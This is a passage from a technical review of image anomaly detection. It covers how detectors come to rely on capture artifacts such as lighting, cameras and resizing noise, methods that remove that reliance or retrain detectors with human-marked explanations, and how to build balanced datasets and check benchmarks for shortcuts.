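| Reverse distillation (teacher-student) | 70.9 → 71.5 | 67.3 → 73.4 | 61.7 → 72.3 |
| CFA | 60.1 → 60.3 | 75.2 → 78.5 | 70.5 → 75.9 |
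| MeanShift | 71.5 → 73.9 | 68.3 → 73.1 | 62.9 → 72.6 |
| CSI | 55.6 → 61.8 | 67.1 → 69.2 | 62.6 → 67.4 |
| Red PANDA | 69.6 → 76.1 | 73.2 → 74.2 | 69.1 → 72.1 |

Carvalho and colleagues describe the improvement on Waterbirds as 5 to 15%, but the figures for water backgrounds show gains of 3.0 to 10.6 points. The gap between land and water backgrounds shrank from 4–7 points to 0.5–2.6 points, so some reliance on the background probably remained.

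Red PANDA is already meant to give each group the same distribution of features. The extra 6.5 points it gained on Camelyon17 suggest that its own losses had left much of the difference between hospitals in place. This agrees with Cohen and colleagues' warning that such methods do less well on real-world data than on curated datasets.

The AUROCs can miss false alarms caused by unfamiliar conditions, which are an important kind of harm. Every image in the water test had a water background, and each hospital had its own test, so a detector could score every bird on water too high by the same amount without lowering its AUROC. The PA score would reveal this error because it compares normal images under unfamiliar conditions with normal images under familiar ones. Carvalho and colleagues report no such comparison, so their results show better separation of birds and of tissue but are weaker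 evidence about false alarms.

Carvalho and colleagues also tested the penalty on Fashion-MNIST, the small pictures of clothing, using changes closer to capture artifacts. They changed hue, texture, lightness and position one after another. With all four changed, the penalty raised the AUROC of five detectors by 2.1 to 6.0 points, but three of the five lost 1.0 to 1.9 points on unaltered pictures. Even with the penalty, all five scored at least about 6 points lower on the altered pictures than on unaltered ones.

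In *A Contrastive Teacher-Student Framework for Novelty Detection under Style Shifts*, Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues (2025) separately tested Red PANDA, with the environment labels it needs, on 12 pairs of datasets that had the same content but different styles. Red PANDA's average AUROC was 78.0% on the familiar style and 63.7% on the new one.

This is weaker evidence against Red PANDA than it looks, because most of the training sets contained only one of the two styles, and labels cannot help a network ignore a difference that is absent from its training data. The training sets for Camelyon17 and Waterbirds did include several environments, and Red PANDA lost only 2.1 points on Camelyon17 and 4.4 on Waterbirds. But seven of the ten detectors that used no labels lost less on Waterbirds, so Red PANDA's small loss is not clear evidence that the labels worked.

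### When features ignore too much

Carvalho and colleagues use a small example to show why a detector also needs informative features. Every input has three numbers, $(x_1,x_2,x_3)$. It is normal if $x_1=x_2$, with both between 0 and 1, and $x_3$ is the environment. All the training inputs have $x_3=0$. There are three possible encoders:

$$f_1=x_1,\qquad f_2=(x_1,x_2),\qquad f_3=(x_1,x_2,x_3).$$

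The encoder $f_1$ ignores the environment, but it gives the normal input (1, 1, 1) and the anomaly (1, 2, 1) the same feature, so no detector could separate them. The encoder $f_3$ keeps everything. With $f_3$, the normal input (0.5, 0.5, 1) from a new environment is a distance of 1 from the nearest training data, while the anomaly (0.5, 0.7, 0) is only about 0.14 away, so a nearest-neighbour score rates the normal input as far more anomalous. With $f_2$, these distances are 0 and 0.14, so the anomaly correctly scores higher.

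The weight on the penalty determines where a real detector falls between these extremes. With MeanShift on digits with coloured backgrounds, a weight of 5 brought the environments together and kept the digits apart, but by 150 the digits had merged too. As the weight increased, AUROC generally rose and then fell, and the best weight varied from 0.1 to 100 depending on the detector and dataset. Choosing a weight would be hard without labelled defects, because the penalty keeps falling even after the features have become useless.

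*Renormaly* changes the brightness, contrast, colour temperature and background of normal images, then finds the directions in feature space along which the features move most. These changes replace nuisance labels. When a new image deviates unusually far from normal along one of these directions, the method reduces the deviation to the level seen in the training images instead of removing it entirely.

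Suppose the typical patch in normal images deviates by 1 along a lighting direction. Under a new lamp, the typical patch deviates by 4 and a stained patch by 8. Scaling these deviations by a quarter gives 1 and 2, so the stain still stands out. Deleting the direction would give 0 for both. Since the scale depends on the median patch, a local defect hardly affects it. But a product discoloured all over would look like a change of lamp and lose its high score.

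On AeBAD-S, the engine blades, the AUROC was 84.1% with no correction, 86.5% with deletion and 87.6% with scaling. On RobustAD, a benchmark of industrial parts photographed under real changes in conditions, it was 83.0%, 83.6% and 85.4%. Deleting the directions scored 1.1 and 1.8 points lower than scaling them, which is consistent with some evidence of defects lying along the same directions as the nuisance. Random directions gave 85.3% and 83.9%, so the choice of direction accounts for only part of the gain.

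Physicists face a related problem, since an error in a detector's calibration can resemble a new signal. *Covariant Contrastive Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Anomaly Detection* (2026) keeps the nuisance in the features but arranges them so that the nuisance shifts them in a straight line, which a statistical test can then allow for. A test that left the nuisance out could not reliably distinguish calibration shifts from injected signals, but one that included it remained sensitive to small signals. The approach requires knowing how the nuisance acts. Physicists can often simulate this, but a factory would have to measure how each lamp setting changes the features.

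### What the labels leave out

Training features to ignore the camera label does not remove an artifact that all the cameras share. If two cameras save files at the same JPEG quality, their features can match perfectly while the anomaly score still depends on compression. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) proves a related result for models that predict labels. When the environments differ too little, no amount of data is enough to recover the features that hold in all of them. Recovery requires each misleading feature to behave differently in at least one environment.

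Red PANDA could increase the network's reliance on an unlabelled artifact. Its main loss rewards any feature that distinguishes images in the same camera group, including lighting if it varies within the group. The generator also leads the network to keep lighting information, which is needed to rebuild a dark image. This would be displacement, similar to the UrbanCars results, in which classifiers trained to ignore the background did worse when the second object was misleading. No published study appears to have tested for displacement in Red PANDA or the penalty by swapping an unlabelled artifact before and after training.

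Both methods can also damage useful information when the groups really differ. Suppose large bottles appear in 90% of one camera's images and 10% of the other's. Features that record size correctly will have different distributions for the two cameras, so both methods push the network to lose or distort size information. The detector could then miss a bottle of the wrong size. The operator would need to balance the bottle sizes across the cameras first, or label the bottle type as well.

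Labelling several nuisances quickly becomes impractical. Five cameras and four lamps make 20 combinations, and the penalty has to match 190 pairs of them. On average, each combination has only a twentieth of the normal images, which makes the distances less reliable. Carvalho and colleagues call the extension to several kinds of shift a non-trivial challenge. Cohen and colleagues believe their method can handle several nuisances but tested it with one at a time.

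### Working without labels

Nuisance labels are often missing. *CausalTAD* (2024), which detects anomalous trajectories, rejects methods that need them because environment labels are hard to obtain for trajectories. Some classifier methods infer the groups instead. *ProME* (2026) briefly trains a classifier, then splits the images into two equal groups by how strongly their features support their class labels. It assumes that the shortcut fails for images with weak support. An anomaly detector can't split its training images this way because they all have the same class label.

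Clustering the images needs no class labels, but *TIF* (2025), a study of malware classifiers, points out that any grouping must expose the unstable information that the model should ignore. Clusters of normal product photographs may follow the product variant more closely than the lamp, and a detector trained to ignore those clusters would ignore differences between products. No published method appears to reliably infer nuisance groups for an image anomaly detector from normal images alone.

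Mirzaei and colleagues do not use groups. They use attribution maps from a pretrained network to find the region most likely to contain the object, distort that region heavily, and train a teacher-student detector to treat the result as an anomaly. The unaltered surroundings then carry no information about which images are anomalous. On MVTec AD with altered backgrounds, the detector's AUROC was 87.6%, compared with 78.0% when the distorted regions were chosen at random. This was still well below the 94.2% it reached with the original backgrounds. The method also depends on the map locating the object. If the pretrained network relies on the background, the method would distort the wrong region.

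Another option is to name the nuisance in words. Yun, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Assisted Feature Transformation for Anomaly Detection*, use CLIP, which represents pictures and text in the same feature space. To ignore colour, the operator writes phrases that name different colours. The software takes the differences between the phrases' features, extracts the main directions $c_k$ and removes them from every image feature $v$:

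$$v'=v-\sum_{k}\frac{\langle v,c_k\rangle}{\langle c_k,c_k\rangle}\,c_k.$$

SPARC makes a similar correction, but with directions taken from calibration images.

On coloured handwritten digits, removing colour raised the AUROC from 92.4% to 97.4%. On Waterbirds, this time with water birds on water as the normal images, removing the background raised it only from 82.3% to 84.8%. Keeping only the directions that describe types of bird gave 95.6%, but this requires the operator to know in advance that the anomalies will be other kinds of bird. Labelling nuisances was appealing because it doesn't require that knowledge. Fine resizing noise is probably also harder to describe to CLIP than a background such as a lake. Yun and colleagues tested industrial images, with phrases for states such as "malformed", but did not try to remove a capture artifact from them.

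Some changes in conditions may not require new features. When *Renormaly* tested a rebuilt store on RobustAD, the new examples alone typically recovered 93% to 99% of the lost AUROC across four pretrained networks. An operator who knows which camera took each picture could also keep a separate store for each camera. But if a camera has never photographed a certain kind of bottle, its store has no example of one, and the detector will probably flag a flawless bottle of that kind. Features that ignore the camera would let the detector compare that bottle with those photographed by the other cameras.

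## Retraining a detector with corrected explanations

A camera label applies to a whole image. An inspector who looks at an attribution map can be more specific, for instance by pointing out that the highlighted glare has nothing to do with the product. Some methods use such corrections to retrain the model:

1. Compute attribution maps for a sample of images.
2. Have a person mark the parts of each image that should not affect the output.
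3. Add a penalty to the training loss for attribution in the marked parts.
4. Retrain the model.
5. Repeat the swap tests, both for the marked artifact and for others.

The loop can only correct artifacts that a person notices, and attribution maps often fail to reveal unknown ones. Most of the evidence that it works comes from supervised classifiers.

### Penalizing attribution in a classifier

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, train a classifier with this loss:

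$$L=E+\lambda_1R+\lambda_2\lVert\theta\rVert^2,\qquad E=-\sum_n\log p_n,\qquad R=\sum_{n,d}A_{nd}\,g_{nd}^2.$$

$E$ is the "right answers" term, in which $p_n$ is the probability the network gives to the correct class of image $n$. $R$ is the "right reasons" term, in which $A_{nd}$ is 1 if a person has marked pixel $d$ of image $n$ as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, and $g_{nd}$ is the derivative of the summed log-probabilities of all classes with respect to that pixel. The derivative measures how much the output would change if the pixel became slightly brighter, so $R$ penalizes the network for responding to marked pixels. $R$ has no effect on images without marks. The last term keeps the network's weights $\theta$ small.

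Ross and colleagues tested the loss on handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square matched the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. Without the penalty, the network classified 99.6% of the training images correctly but only 55% of the test images. With the squares marked and the penalty applied, it reached about 96% on the test images, the same as on ordinary digits.

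Another experiment by Ross and colleagues shows that penalizing reliance on one feature can make a network rely on another. Two rules predicted the class of some tiny coloured images equally well, one based on the corner pixels and the other on three pixels in the top row. Ordinary training always produced a network that used the corners. When the corners were penalized, the network switched to the top row, though over a wide range of penalty strengths it used both. Both rules were acceptable here, but in an inspection system the next most useful feature could be another artifact.

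Choosing the penalty strength $\lambda_1$ is difficult because validation images often contain the same artifact as the training images, so a network that relies on the artifact still gets high validation accuracy. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the first two terms are about equally large. In their tests, a tenfold error in either direction made little difference, but a much stronger penalty lowered the network's accuracy to chance level.

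### When the output is a distance

An anomaly detector trained on normal images has no class labels, so its distance from normal has to replace the "right answers" term. For a one-class detector with score $o(x)=\lVert\phi(x)-c\rVert^2$, the direct translation is

$$L=\frac1N\sum_n o(x_n)+\lambda\sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial o(x_n)}{\partial x_{nd}}\Big)^2,\qquad \frac{\partial o}{\partial x_d}=2\,(\phi(x)-c)^{\top}\frac{\partial\phi}{\partial x_d}.$$

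This penalty barely works on normal images. Training moves their features close to $c$, which makes the score's derivative almost zero whether or not the detector relies on the marked pixels. For example, let $\phi=s+3a$ and $c=0$, where $s$ is surface damage and $a$ is a change in the border, so the score is $(s+3a)^2$. Its derivative with respect to $a$ is $6(s+3a)$, which is zero for every training image with no damage and the usual border. But a new border with $a=1$ raises the score to 9, while damage of $s=1$ raises it only to 1.

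One solution is to penalize the response of the features instead of the score:

$$\lambda\sum_{n,d}A_{nd}\,\Big\lVert\frac{\partial\phi(x_n)}{\partial x_{nd}}\Big\rVert^2.$$

In the example, this penalty is $9\lambda$ even on a normal image, so training reduces the weight on the border. But as with the penalty on altered copies, a network could minimize it by giving every image the same features, so training also needs images with synthetic or real defects that the detector must score highly. The original penalty works with these images too, because their features are not close to $c$.

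To keep the score steady when a marked pixel changes, an autoencoder has to copy the change into its reconstruction rather than ignore it, which is the same problem that arises with randomized lighting. Convolutional networks apply the same filters across the whole image, so a network that learns to copy glare on the background could also learn to copy scratches on the product. Leaving the marked pixels out of the reconstruction error avoids this.

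A nearest-neighbour detector has no weights to retrain. An operator could multiply each feature's contribution to the distance by a trainable weight, but training these weights would also require examples of defects, because setting them all to zero would otherwise minimize the penalty.

### Training on outlined defects

Liznerski and colleagues ran one of the closest experiments on an anomaly detector. Their detector's score is the sum of its own heatmap, so they could train the map directly without a separate attribution method. Instead of marking irrelevant areas, they used outlines of real defects:

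$$\min\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\left[\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m(1-Y_{ij})H_{ij}-\log\Big(1-\exp\Big(-\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^mY_{ij}H_{ij}\Big)\Big)\right].$$

$H_{ij}$ is the heatmap's value at pixel $j$ of image $i$, $m$ is the number of pixels, and $Y_{ij}$ is 1 inside a defect and 0 elsewhere. The first part lowers the heatmap's values outside the defect, and the second raises them inside. The second part would be infinite for an image without a defect, so it can apply only to defective images.

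Liznerski and colleagues added one image of each defect type, with the defect outlined, to the training set. This came to three to eight images per MVTec AD category. The mean pixel AUROC, which is computed over pixels instead of whole images, rose from 0.92 to 0.96. It improved in 14 of the 15 categories, and the largest gain was for pills, from 0.81 to 0.97.

Pixel AUROC measures localization. The experiment does not test artifact removal, because it never changes an artifact to see whether the score moves. The new training set added real defects together with their outlines, so the outlines may not account for the whole gain. The objective penalizes a reflection that raises the map outside an outline in a training image, but it does not directly limit the response to a reflection that first appears after training.

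### Spreading attention over normal images

Venkataramanan, Peng and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Guided Anomaly Localization in Images*, also train a detector through its maps, but without marks. Their detector, CAVGA, is a type of autoencoder. An attribution method called Grad-CAM produces a map $G$ with values between 0 and 1, and an extra loss pushes the map to cover the entire normal image:

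$$L_{ae}=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i,j}(1-G_{ij}),$$

where $|G|$ is the number of values in the map. On a new image, the areas that the map does not cover count as anomalous. Adding this loss raised the average overlap with the true defects on MVTec AD from 0.33 to 0.47, measured as the shared area divided by the combined area.

A second version adds a classifier and 35 defective training images without outlines. On normal images that the classifier gets right, the loss expands the map for the "normal" class and shrinks the map for the "anomalous" class. This raised the overlap from 0.48 to 0.60. Shrinking the "anomalous" map resembles an attribution penalty, because it suppresses anything in a normal image that counts as evidence of a defect, including reflections.

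Venkataramanan and colleagues argue that supervising the maps prevents decisions based on the wrong areas. The overlap figures only partly support this, since they measure the maps, not the effect of changing an artifact. The first loss could even increase reliance on the background, because it rewards a map that covers the conveyor belt as well as the product. An operator who has marked the belt could reverse the loss there by replacing $1-G_{ij}$ with $G_{ij}$.

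### Verdicts on explained alarms

Inspectors and analysts often review alarms anyway, so their verdicts can provide feedback with little extra work. Siddiqui, Stokes and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Cyber Attacks Using Anomaly Detection with Explanations and Expert Feedback*, tried this on two weeks of activity from more than two million computers. Their detector was an isolation forest, not a deep network. It repeatedly splits the data at random and gives high anomaly scores to items that are isolated after only a few splits.

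Each alarm came with the three measurements that contributed most to it, such as an unusual number of failed logins. A security analyst decided whether the alarm was a real attack. The method then changed the weights of the splits so that items similar to false alarms looked more normal and items similar to real attacks looked more anomalous. *Feedback Guided Anomaly Discovery via Online Optimization* (Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues, 2018) had introduced this way of updating the weights.

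Over three iterations, the number of real attacks among the reviewed alarms rose from 1 to 9 to 20, and the number of false alarms fell from 11 to 4 to 0. But all the attacks were of one type, repeated attempts to guess a password for remote access. To find other types, Siddiqui and colleagues returned to the original detector and labelled these attacks as false alarms. The detector then stopped flagging them. The next three iterations found 0, 1 and 2 attacks of other types, along with 10, 17 and 23 false alarms.

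The second round shows a risk of having the analyst judge each alarm as a whole. The analyst does not mark which measurement was misleading, so the update suppresses all similar alarms. An inspector who dismisses alarms caused by glare could likewise teach a detector to ignore shiny scratches. The study also did not test the analyst without explanations, so how much the explanations contributed to the result is unknown.

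The choice of cases to review also matters. An operator who reviews only alarms never corrects a missed defect, and misses were the main harm when smoother resizing lowered the scores in Kauffmann and colleagues' experiment. *Detecting Irregular Network Activity with Adversarial Learning and Expert Feedback* (2022) describes a method that instead sends experts the 5% of cases in which a deep detector is least certain. Its F1 score was on average 4.17% better than the next best model's. The uncertain cases can include misses, but they would leave out errors that the detector makes confidently because of an artifact.

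Feedback can also be used without changing the detector. *Improve black-box sequential anomaly detector relevancy with limited user feedback* (2020) groups similar alarms and ranks them by how often users found alarms in the same group relevant. This can save reviewers time, but the detector's anomaly score still depends on the artifact as much as before.

### Removing features without full retraining

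Some repairs remove the features that carry the artifact and keep the rest of the network. The main results all come from classifiers.

Kauffmann and colleagues repaired CLIP, which several anomaly detectors use for their features. Using an attribution method that explains why a network represents two images as similar, they found that much of the similarity between two pictures of garbage trucks came from a logo in the corner. A classifier built on CLIP's features distinguished eight kinds of truck with 85.0% accuracy, but this fell to 80.5% when they added the logo to every picture.

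They then removed from an early layer of CLIP the feature maps that responded most strongly to text. Accuracy was 85.0% on the pictures with the logo and 85.2% on the originals, so the repair removed the measured harm from this artifact without hurting performance on this task. Adding the logo to every picture is close to a swap test, although smaller changes in the output may not affect accuracy.

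The repair covered only text. On pictures of fish, CLIP's features responded to people in the background, and accuracy fell from 86.5% to 83.8% when all the pictures contained people. Kauffmann and colleagues report no repair for this problem. Removing text features could also harm a detector that has to find misprinted capsules.

A pruning method by Linhardt, Müller and Montavon (2024) can reduce a network's reliance on an artifact that nobody has identified. It starts from images whose explanations a person has accepted and weakens the parts of the network that aren't used for those images. Such a review can miss a shortcut if none of the images show the artifact. BIFOLD gives the example of a skin lesion classifier that responds to coloured patches next to the lesion. Given a clean set of images, the method makes such errors much less likely, but avoiding damage to useful neurons remains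 future work.

Pruning neurons that are inactive on trusted images could remove the features an anomaly detector needs to detect defects. The trusted images show normal products, and a neuron that responds only to cracks is as inactive on them as one that responds only to coloured patches. To avoid this, the trusted set would need to include defects, and even then the method might prune features for types of defect that the set lacks.

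In *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues used labels to find the features to remove. A single neuron often responds to both the object and the artifact, so switching it off would lose useful information. So they trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a classifier's features as a larger set of units, only a few of which are active at a time. They switched off the 1% of units that correlated most strongly with the artifact, converted the rest back into ordinary features and passed these to the classifier's unchanged final layer.

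The experiments use Waterbirds and images of skin lesions from the ISIC collection, where half of the harmless lesions but only 0.5% of the malignant ones appear with coloured bandages. The table gives accuracy on the worst group, such as malignant lesions with bandages, using 25 labelled images from each of the four groups. The last two columns show results for established methods, one that retrains only the final layer and one that balances the groups by leaving out images.

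| Dataset and network | No repair | Units switched off | Final layer retrained | Groups balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, ResNet50 | 33.5 | 74.9 | 20.6 | 27.7 |
| Skin lesions, AlexNet | 38.6 | 52.8 | 47.0 | 45.2 |
| Waterbirds, ResNet50 | 67.9 | 83.3 | 78.4 | 59.0 |
| Waterbirds, AlexNet | 20.2 | 41.2 | 58.4 | 53.1 |

The repair improved every network, but some much more than others. AlexNet still misclassified most birds in the worst group, which suggests that it still relied heavily on the background. With 200 labelled images per group, both established methods did better than the repair on AlexNet for both datasets.

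One variation is especially relevant to anomaly detection, where an operator may have only normal images. Ahsan and colleagues repeated the skin lesion test using labels only for harmless lesions with and without bandages. Worst-group accuracy with ResNet50 was 74.3%, almost the same as when all four groups were labeled. An operator could similarly compare normal products with and without glare, switch off the units that respond to glare, and then measure distances.

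It is less clear that a detector would still find defects. In the plot for ResNet50 on Waterbirds, accuracy stayed roughly level until more than 70% of the units were turned off, so a two-class classifier evidently needs few of them. A detector may need many more, because nobody knows in advance which units will respond to the next defect.

Related methods work with a direction in feature space instead of single units. Anders, Weber and colleagues insert layers into a classifier to block the features of an artifact, and a later variant penalizes the classifier's sensitivity along the artifact's direction during training. This penalty could suit artifacts from lighting or compression, which affect the whole image and so leave no specific region for a person to mark.

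### How a network can satisfy the penalty and still use the artifact

The penalty of Ross and colleagues measures how much the score responds to a very small change in a pixel. The score can be unaffected by small changes and still shift under a large one. Suppose a border is either black or white, and the score is flat near both values but 3 points higher for white. The derivative with respect to the border is zero in every training image, so the penalty is also zero, but swapping the border's color changes the score by 3 points. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that these derivatives can be zero far from a classifier's decision boundary.

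Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, compared four penalties for classifiers, using boxes drawn around the objects. Each leaves the network some freedom to keep using an artifact:

| Penalty | What it rewards | What it leaves unconstrained |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | A map that fills the box and is empty outside it | Negative attribution |
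| Per-pixel cross-entropy | High attribution throughout the box | Everything outside the box |
| RRR* (generalized from Ross and colleagues) | Low attribution outside the box | Everything inside the box, including any background there |
| Energy | A large share of the positive attribution inside the box | Negative attribution and the total amount outside the box |

The energy penalty depends on the share of attribution inside the box, so a network can lower the penalty without responding less to the background. If a map has 10 units inside the box and 5 outside, the share inside is 67%. Raising the inside amount to 45 increases the share to 90%, but the background still contributes 5. This is progress if the extra attribution comes from defects, but not if it comes from normal texture. Ignoring negative attribution would also be a problem for an anomaly detector, because an artifact that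 lowers the score can hide a defect.

A map may also locate a defect correctly without showing what caused the detector's response. Each value in the map depends on all the pixels in its receptive field, so a high value inside a defect's outline can partly reflect the background next to it. When Liznerski and colleagues widened the receptive field from 53 to 243 pixels in a version of their detector, the pixel AUROC on MVTec AD fell from 0.88 to 0.75. Penalizing the map outside the outline does not prevent this influence.

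Rao and colleagues tested guided networks on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the bird during training. They drew boxes on 1% of the training images. On water birds photographed on land, accuracy rose from 43.4% to 56.1% with the energy penalty and to 51.1% with L1. Guessing would give 50%, so the better network probably still relied heavily on the background. More boxes might have helped, but marking 1% of the images was enough to improve the maps considerably on PASCAL VOC.

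Repeated penalties can also lead networks to rely on an artifact again. Ross and colleagues trained a series of networks without human marks, penalizing each one for using the pixels that had mattered most to its predecessors. On the digits with grey squares, the second network reached normal accuracy. But by the last iteration, the networks were sometimes using the squares again, possibly because the penalties had made the digits themselves harder to use.

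### What annotation costs

Retraining can work with few marked images. On PASCAL VOC, Rao and colleagues drew boxes on 25 images, or 1% of the training set. Training with these boxes raised the share of attribution inside the boxes by up to 23 points, while the F1 score fell by 0.3 points. Boxes on 10% of the images worked about as well as boxes on all of them.

The boxes don't have to be precise either. Enlarging them by up to 50% made almost no difference with the energy penalty, though it clearly weakened L1. An inspector could therefore draw a loose box around a product in a few seconds. The objective of Liznerski and colleagues requires someone to find a defective product first, and outlining a fine scratch on it takes more care.

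Marks are also more effective if training uses them often. In Ross and colleagues' experiment with coloured images, the network needed about 1,000 marked images, or 5% of the dataset, to switch to the other rule. When every training batch included marked images, 50 were enough.

Verdicts that require an investigation take far longer. The analyst who worked with Siddiqui and colleagues could review only about 20 alarms a week alongside other duties, so even a few rounds of feedback took weeks.

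Software can reduce the work by grouping similar attribution maps so that a person can label a whole group at once. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) found that this worked poorly when the features were complex or exceptions to the shortcut were rare. The study also compared five repairs for classifiers with little training data. Methods based on explanations generally did better than the others, and the most consistent one added edited images to the training set. But the validation images contained so few exceptions that choosing the settings was unreliable for all five.

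If an artifact always appears in the same place, one mark covers every image, but cropping it out is simpler and prevents the detector from responding to those pixels. Marking individual images is more useful for artifacts that move, such as glare on a curved surface.

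## Building datasets in which artifacts carry no information

Retraining a detector with marked images repairs a fault that the original images made possible. An operator who is still collecting images can prevent some of these faults. An artifact $a$ carries no information about defects if it is equally common among good and defective products:

$$P(a\mid\text{good})=P(a\mid\text{defective}).$$

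Good and defective products have to be photographed with the same cameras and lamps, in the same sessions, and their images processed with the same software. If the watermark in the horse pictures had been as common in the other training images, responding to it would not have helped the detector that Liznerski and colleagues trained.

This kind of balance affects training only if the detector learns from labelled anomalies. A detector trained only on good products instead needs normal images from all the conditions it will be used in. Suppose its training images all come from camera 1, while the test set contains equal numbers of good and defective products from camera 2. The camera carries no information about defects in that test, but every good product may still score above the threshold.

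### A plan with two cameras and two lamps

Suppose an operator has 40 good and 40 defective bottles, two cameras and two lamps. Photographing every bottle with every combination of camera and lamp gives 320 images, with 40 good and 40 defective bottles for each combination. The operator mixes good and defective bottles in random order within each session, so that dust on the lens or a lamp that is still warming up affects both alike. The operator then resizes and compresses all the files in the same way.

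The table shows invented average scores from a detector whose training images all came from camera 1 and lamp A.

| | Camera 1, lamp A | Camera 1, lamp B | Camera 2, lamp A | Camera 2, lamp B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good bottles | 2 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| Defective bottles | 6 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Effect of the defect | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

Each column compares good and defective bottles under identical conditions. Every bottle appears in all four columns, so the operator can also run a swap test on each one. In the top row, lamp B adds 3 to the score of a good bottle and camera 2 adds 1, which risks false alarms. The bottom row shows that lamp B halves the effect of a defect. A separate threshold for each lamp would correct the higher scores of good bottles but not the weaker response to defects.

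Suppose a factory photographs good bottles with camera 1 and lamp A, and sends rejects to a laboratory that uses camera 2 and lamp B. The only anomaly scores available are then 2 for the good bottles and 8 for the rejects. The defect, the camera and the lamp all contribute to the difference of 6, and no analysis of these images can separate their effects.

An operator who can take only half the images might photograph good bottles under 1A and 2B, and defective ones under 1B and 2A. Each camera and each lamp is then equally common in both groups. The average score is 4 for good bottles and 7 for defective ones, and the difference of 3 matches the average effect in the full plan. This works only because the effects of camera and lamp add up. If camera 2 and lamp B together cause a glare that adds another 2 points, the average for good bottles rises to 5 and the defect appears to add only 2.

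The half plan is worse as training data for a detector that learns from labelled defects, because the detector can predict the label perfectly from the combination of camera and lamp. Artifacts therefore have to be balanced jointly as well as one at a time.

Some published datasets come close to the full plan. *Visual Anomaly Detection under Complex View-Illumination Interplay* provides 120 images of each specimen, taken from different angles under ten lighting conditions, or 12 images per condition if they are evenly divided.

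### Checking the data with simple rules

Before training a network, the operator can test whether a trivial rule separates good products from defective ones. Useful measurements include file size, image width and height, average brightness, the position of the product and the time of the recording. The operator ranks the test images by each measurement and computes the AUROC of each ranking, which should be close to 0.5. A value far below 0.5 is as suspicious as one far above, because reversing the ranking would then separate the two classes.

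The operator should also fit a small classifier, such as a decision tree, to all the measurements together. In the half plan, the camera and the lamp each have an AUROC of 0.5 on their own, but a tree that uses both separates the groups perfectly.

Chance limits how much the check can reveal. For a rule that carries no information, the standard error of the AUROC with $n_0$ good and $n_1$ defective products is approximately

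$$\sqrt{\frac{n_0+n_1+1}{12\,n_0\,n_1}}.$$

With 40 good products and 40 defective ones, this is 0.065, so a useless rule will usually score between 0.37 and 0.63. With 40 good products and five defective ones, the range widens to 0.23 to 0.77, and a strong artifact could go unnoticed. Several photographs of the same bottle count as one product.

A rule based on brightness or file size may separate normal from anomalous images because of the defect itself rather than an artifact. Scorch marks make an image darker, and a missing label can make its file smaller. Repeating the measurement on the area outside the defect helps to show whether the defect or an artifact explains the difference.

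The operator can check coverage without images of defects by testing whether the same rules separate the normal training images from images of good products taken during deployment. If file size separates them, the deployment images may have a type of compression that the training images lack.

*We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection* (Röchner, Kammler and colleagues, 2025) tests a rule that counts how many of an item's features lie below the 5% point or above the 95% point of the training data. On ADBench, a collection of 57 tabular datasets, the rule ranked second among five methods, and its results did not differ significantly from those of the other four. Yet it cannot detect an anomaly in the middle of a ring of normal points, where no single feature is extreme. Its success suggests that many of the datasets are easy, but it is not evidence of artifacts, because extreme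 values can be real signs of an anomaly.

### Noise from faulty resizing

Researchers have repaired several benchmarks that failed such checks. Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *CSI*, examined two popular sets of outside images for detectors trained on CIFAR-10, made by shrinking pictures from the LSUN and ImageNet collections. Faulty resizing had left visible noise in the images. Their rule measures how much neighbouring pixels differ,

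$$\text{TV}(x)=\sum_{(i,j)\ \text{neighbours}}(x_i-x_j)^2,$$

and scores an image by how far this total lies from the training average. They then built new sets with a correct resizing method and tested the rule and four trained detectors on both versions. These are the AUROCs, in percent:

| Method | LSUN, original | LSUN, rebuilt | ImageNet, original | ImageNet, rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness rule | 95.7 | 44.1 | 90.5 | 52.8 |
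| Rotation prediction | 89.2 | 77.7 | 90.5 | 83.2 |
| Rotation and shift prediction | 92.8 | 81.6 | 94.2 | 86.7 |
| GOAD | 89.3 | 78.8 | 91.8 | 83.3 |
| CSI | 97.5 | 90.3 | 97.6 | 93.3 |

On the original LSUN set, the rule did better than three of the four detectors. On the rebuilt sets, it was close to chance.

Rebuilding the outside images lowered the detectors' scores but did not change their reliance on fine noise, because the detectors had learned only from CIFAR-10. CSI still ranked first, and its lead over the next best detector on LSUN grew from 4.7 to 8.7 points, so the noise had made its advantage look smaller.

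The drops of 4 to 11 points do not exactly measure reliance on the noise, because Tack and colleagues also selected new pictures. For example, they left out ImageNet classes that overlap with CIFAR-10. Resizing the same pictures with both methods would have isolated the noise.

The smoothness rule also reached 85.9% on SVHN, which was not part of the repair. SVHN's house numbers are simpler images than CIFAR-10's photographs, as the file sizes measured by Serrà and colleagues also suggest, so better resizing would probably not remove this difference.

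### Anomalies at the end of a recording

In time series, such as a server's load measured every minute, the position of an anomaly can be an artifact, because many machines run until they fail and the recording stops soon afterwards. Wu and Keogh (2020), in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, found that anomalies in part of a widely used Yahoo benchmark cluster towards the end. An algorithm that always flags the last point therefore has a good chance of being right. This rule is useless in live use, where every new measurement is the last point when it arrives.

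Wu and Keogh also solved 316 of the benchmark's 367 series (86.1%) with one line of code each. For 193 of these, the code only had to flag jumps between neighbouring points above a fixed size. The result shows that the anomalies are easy to isolate, but Wu and Keogh used the labels to find the best settings for each series, so a single rule with fixed settings would solve fewer.

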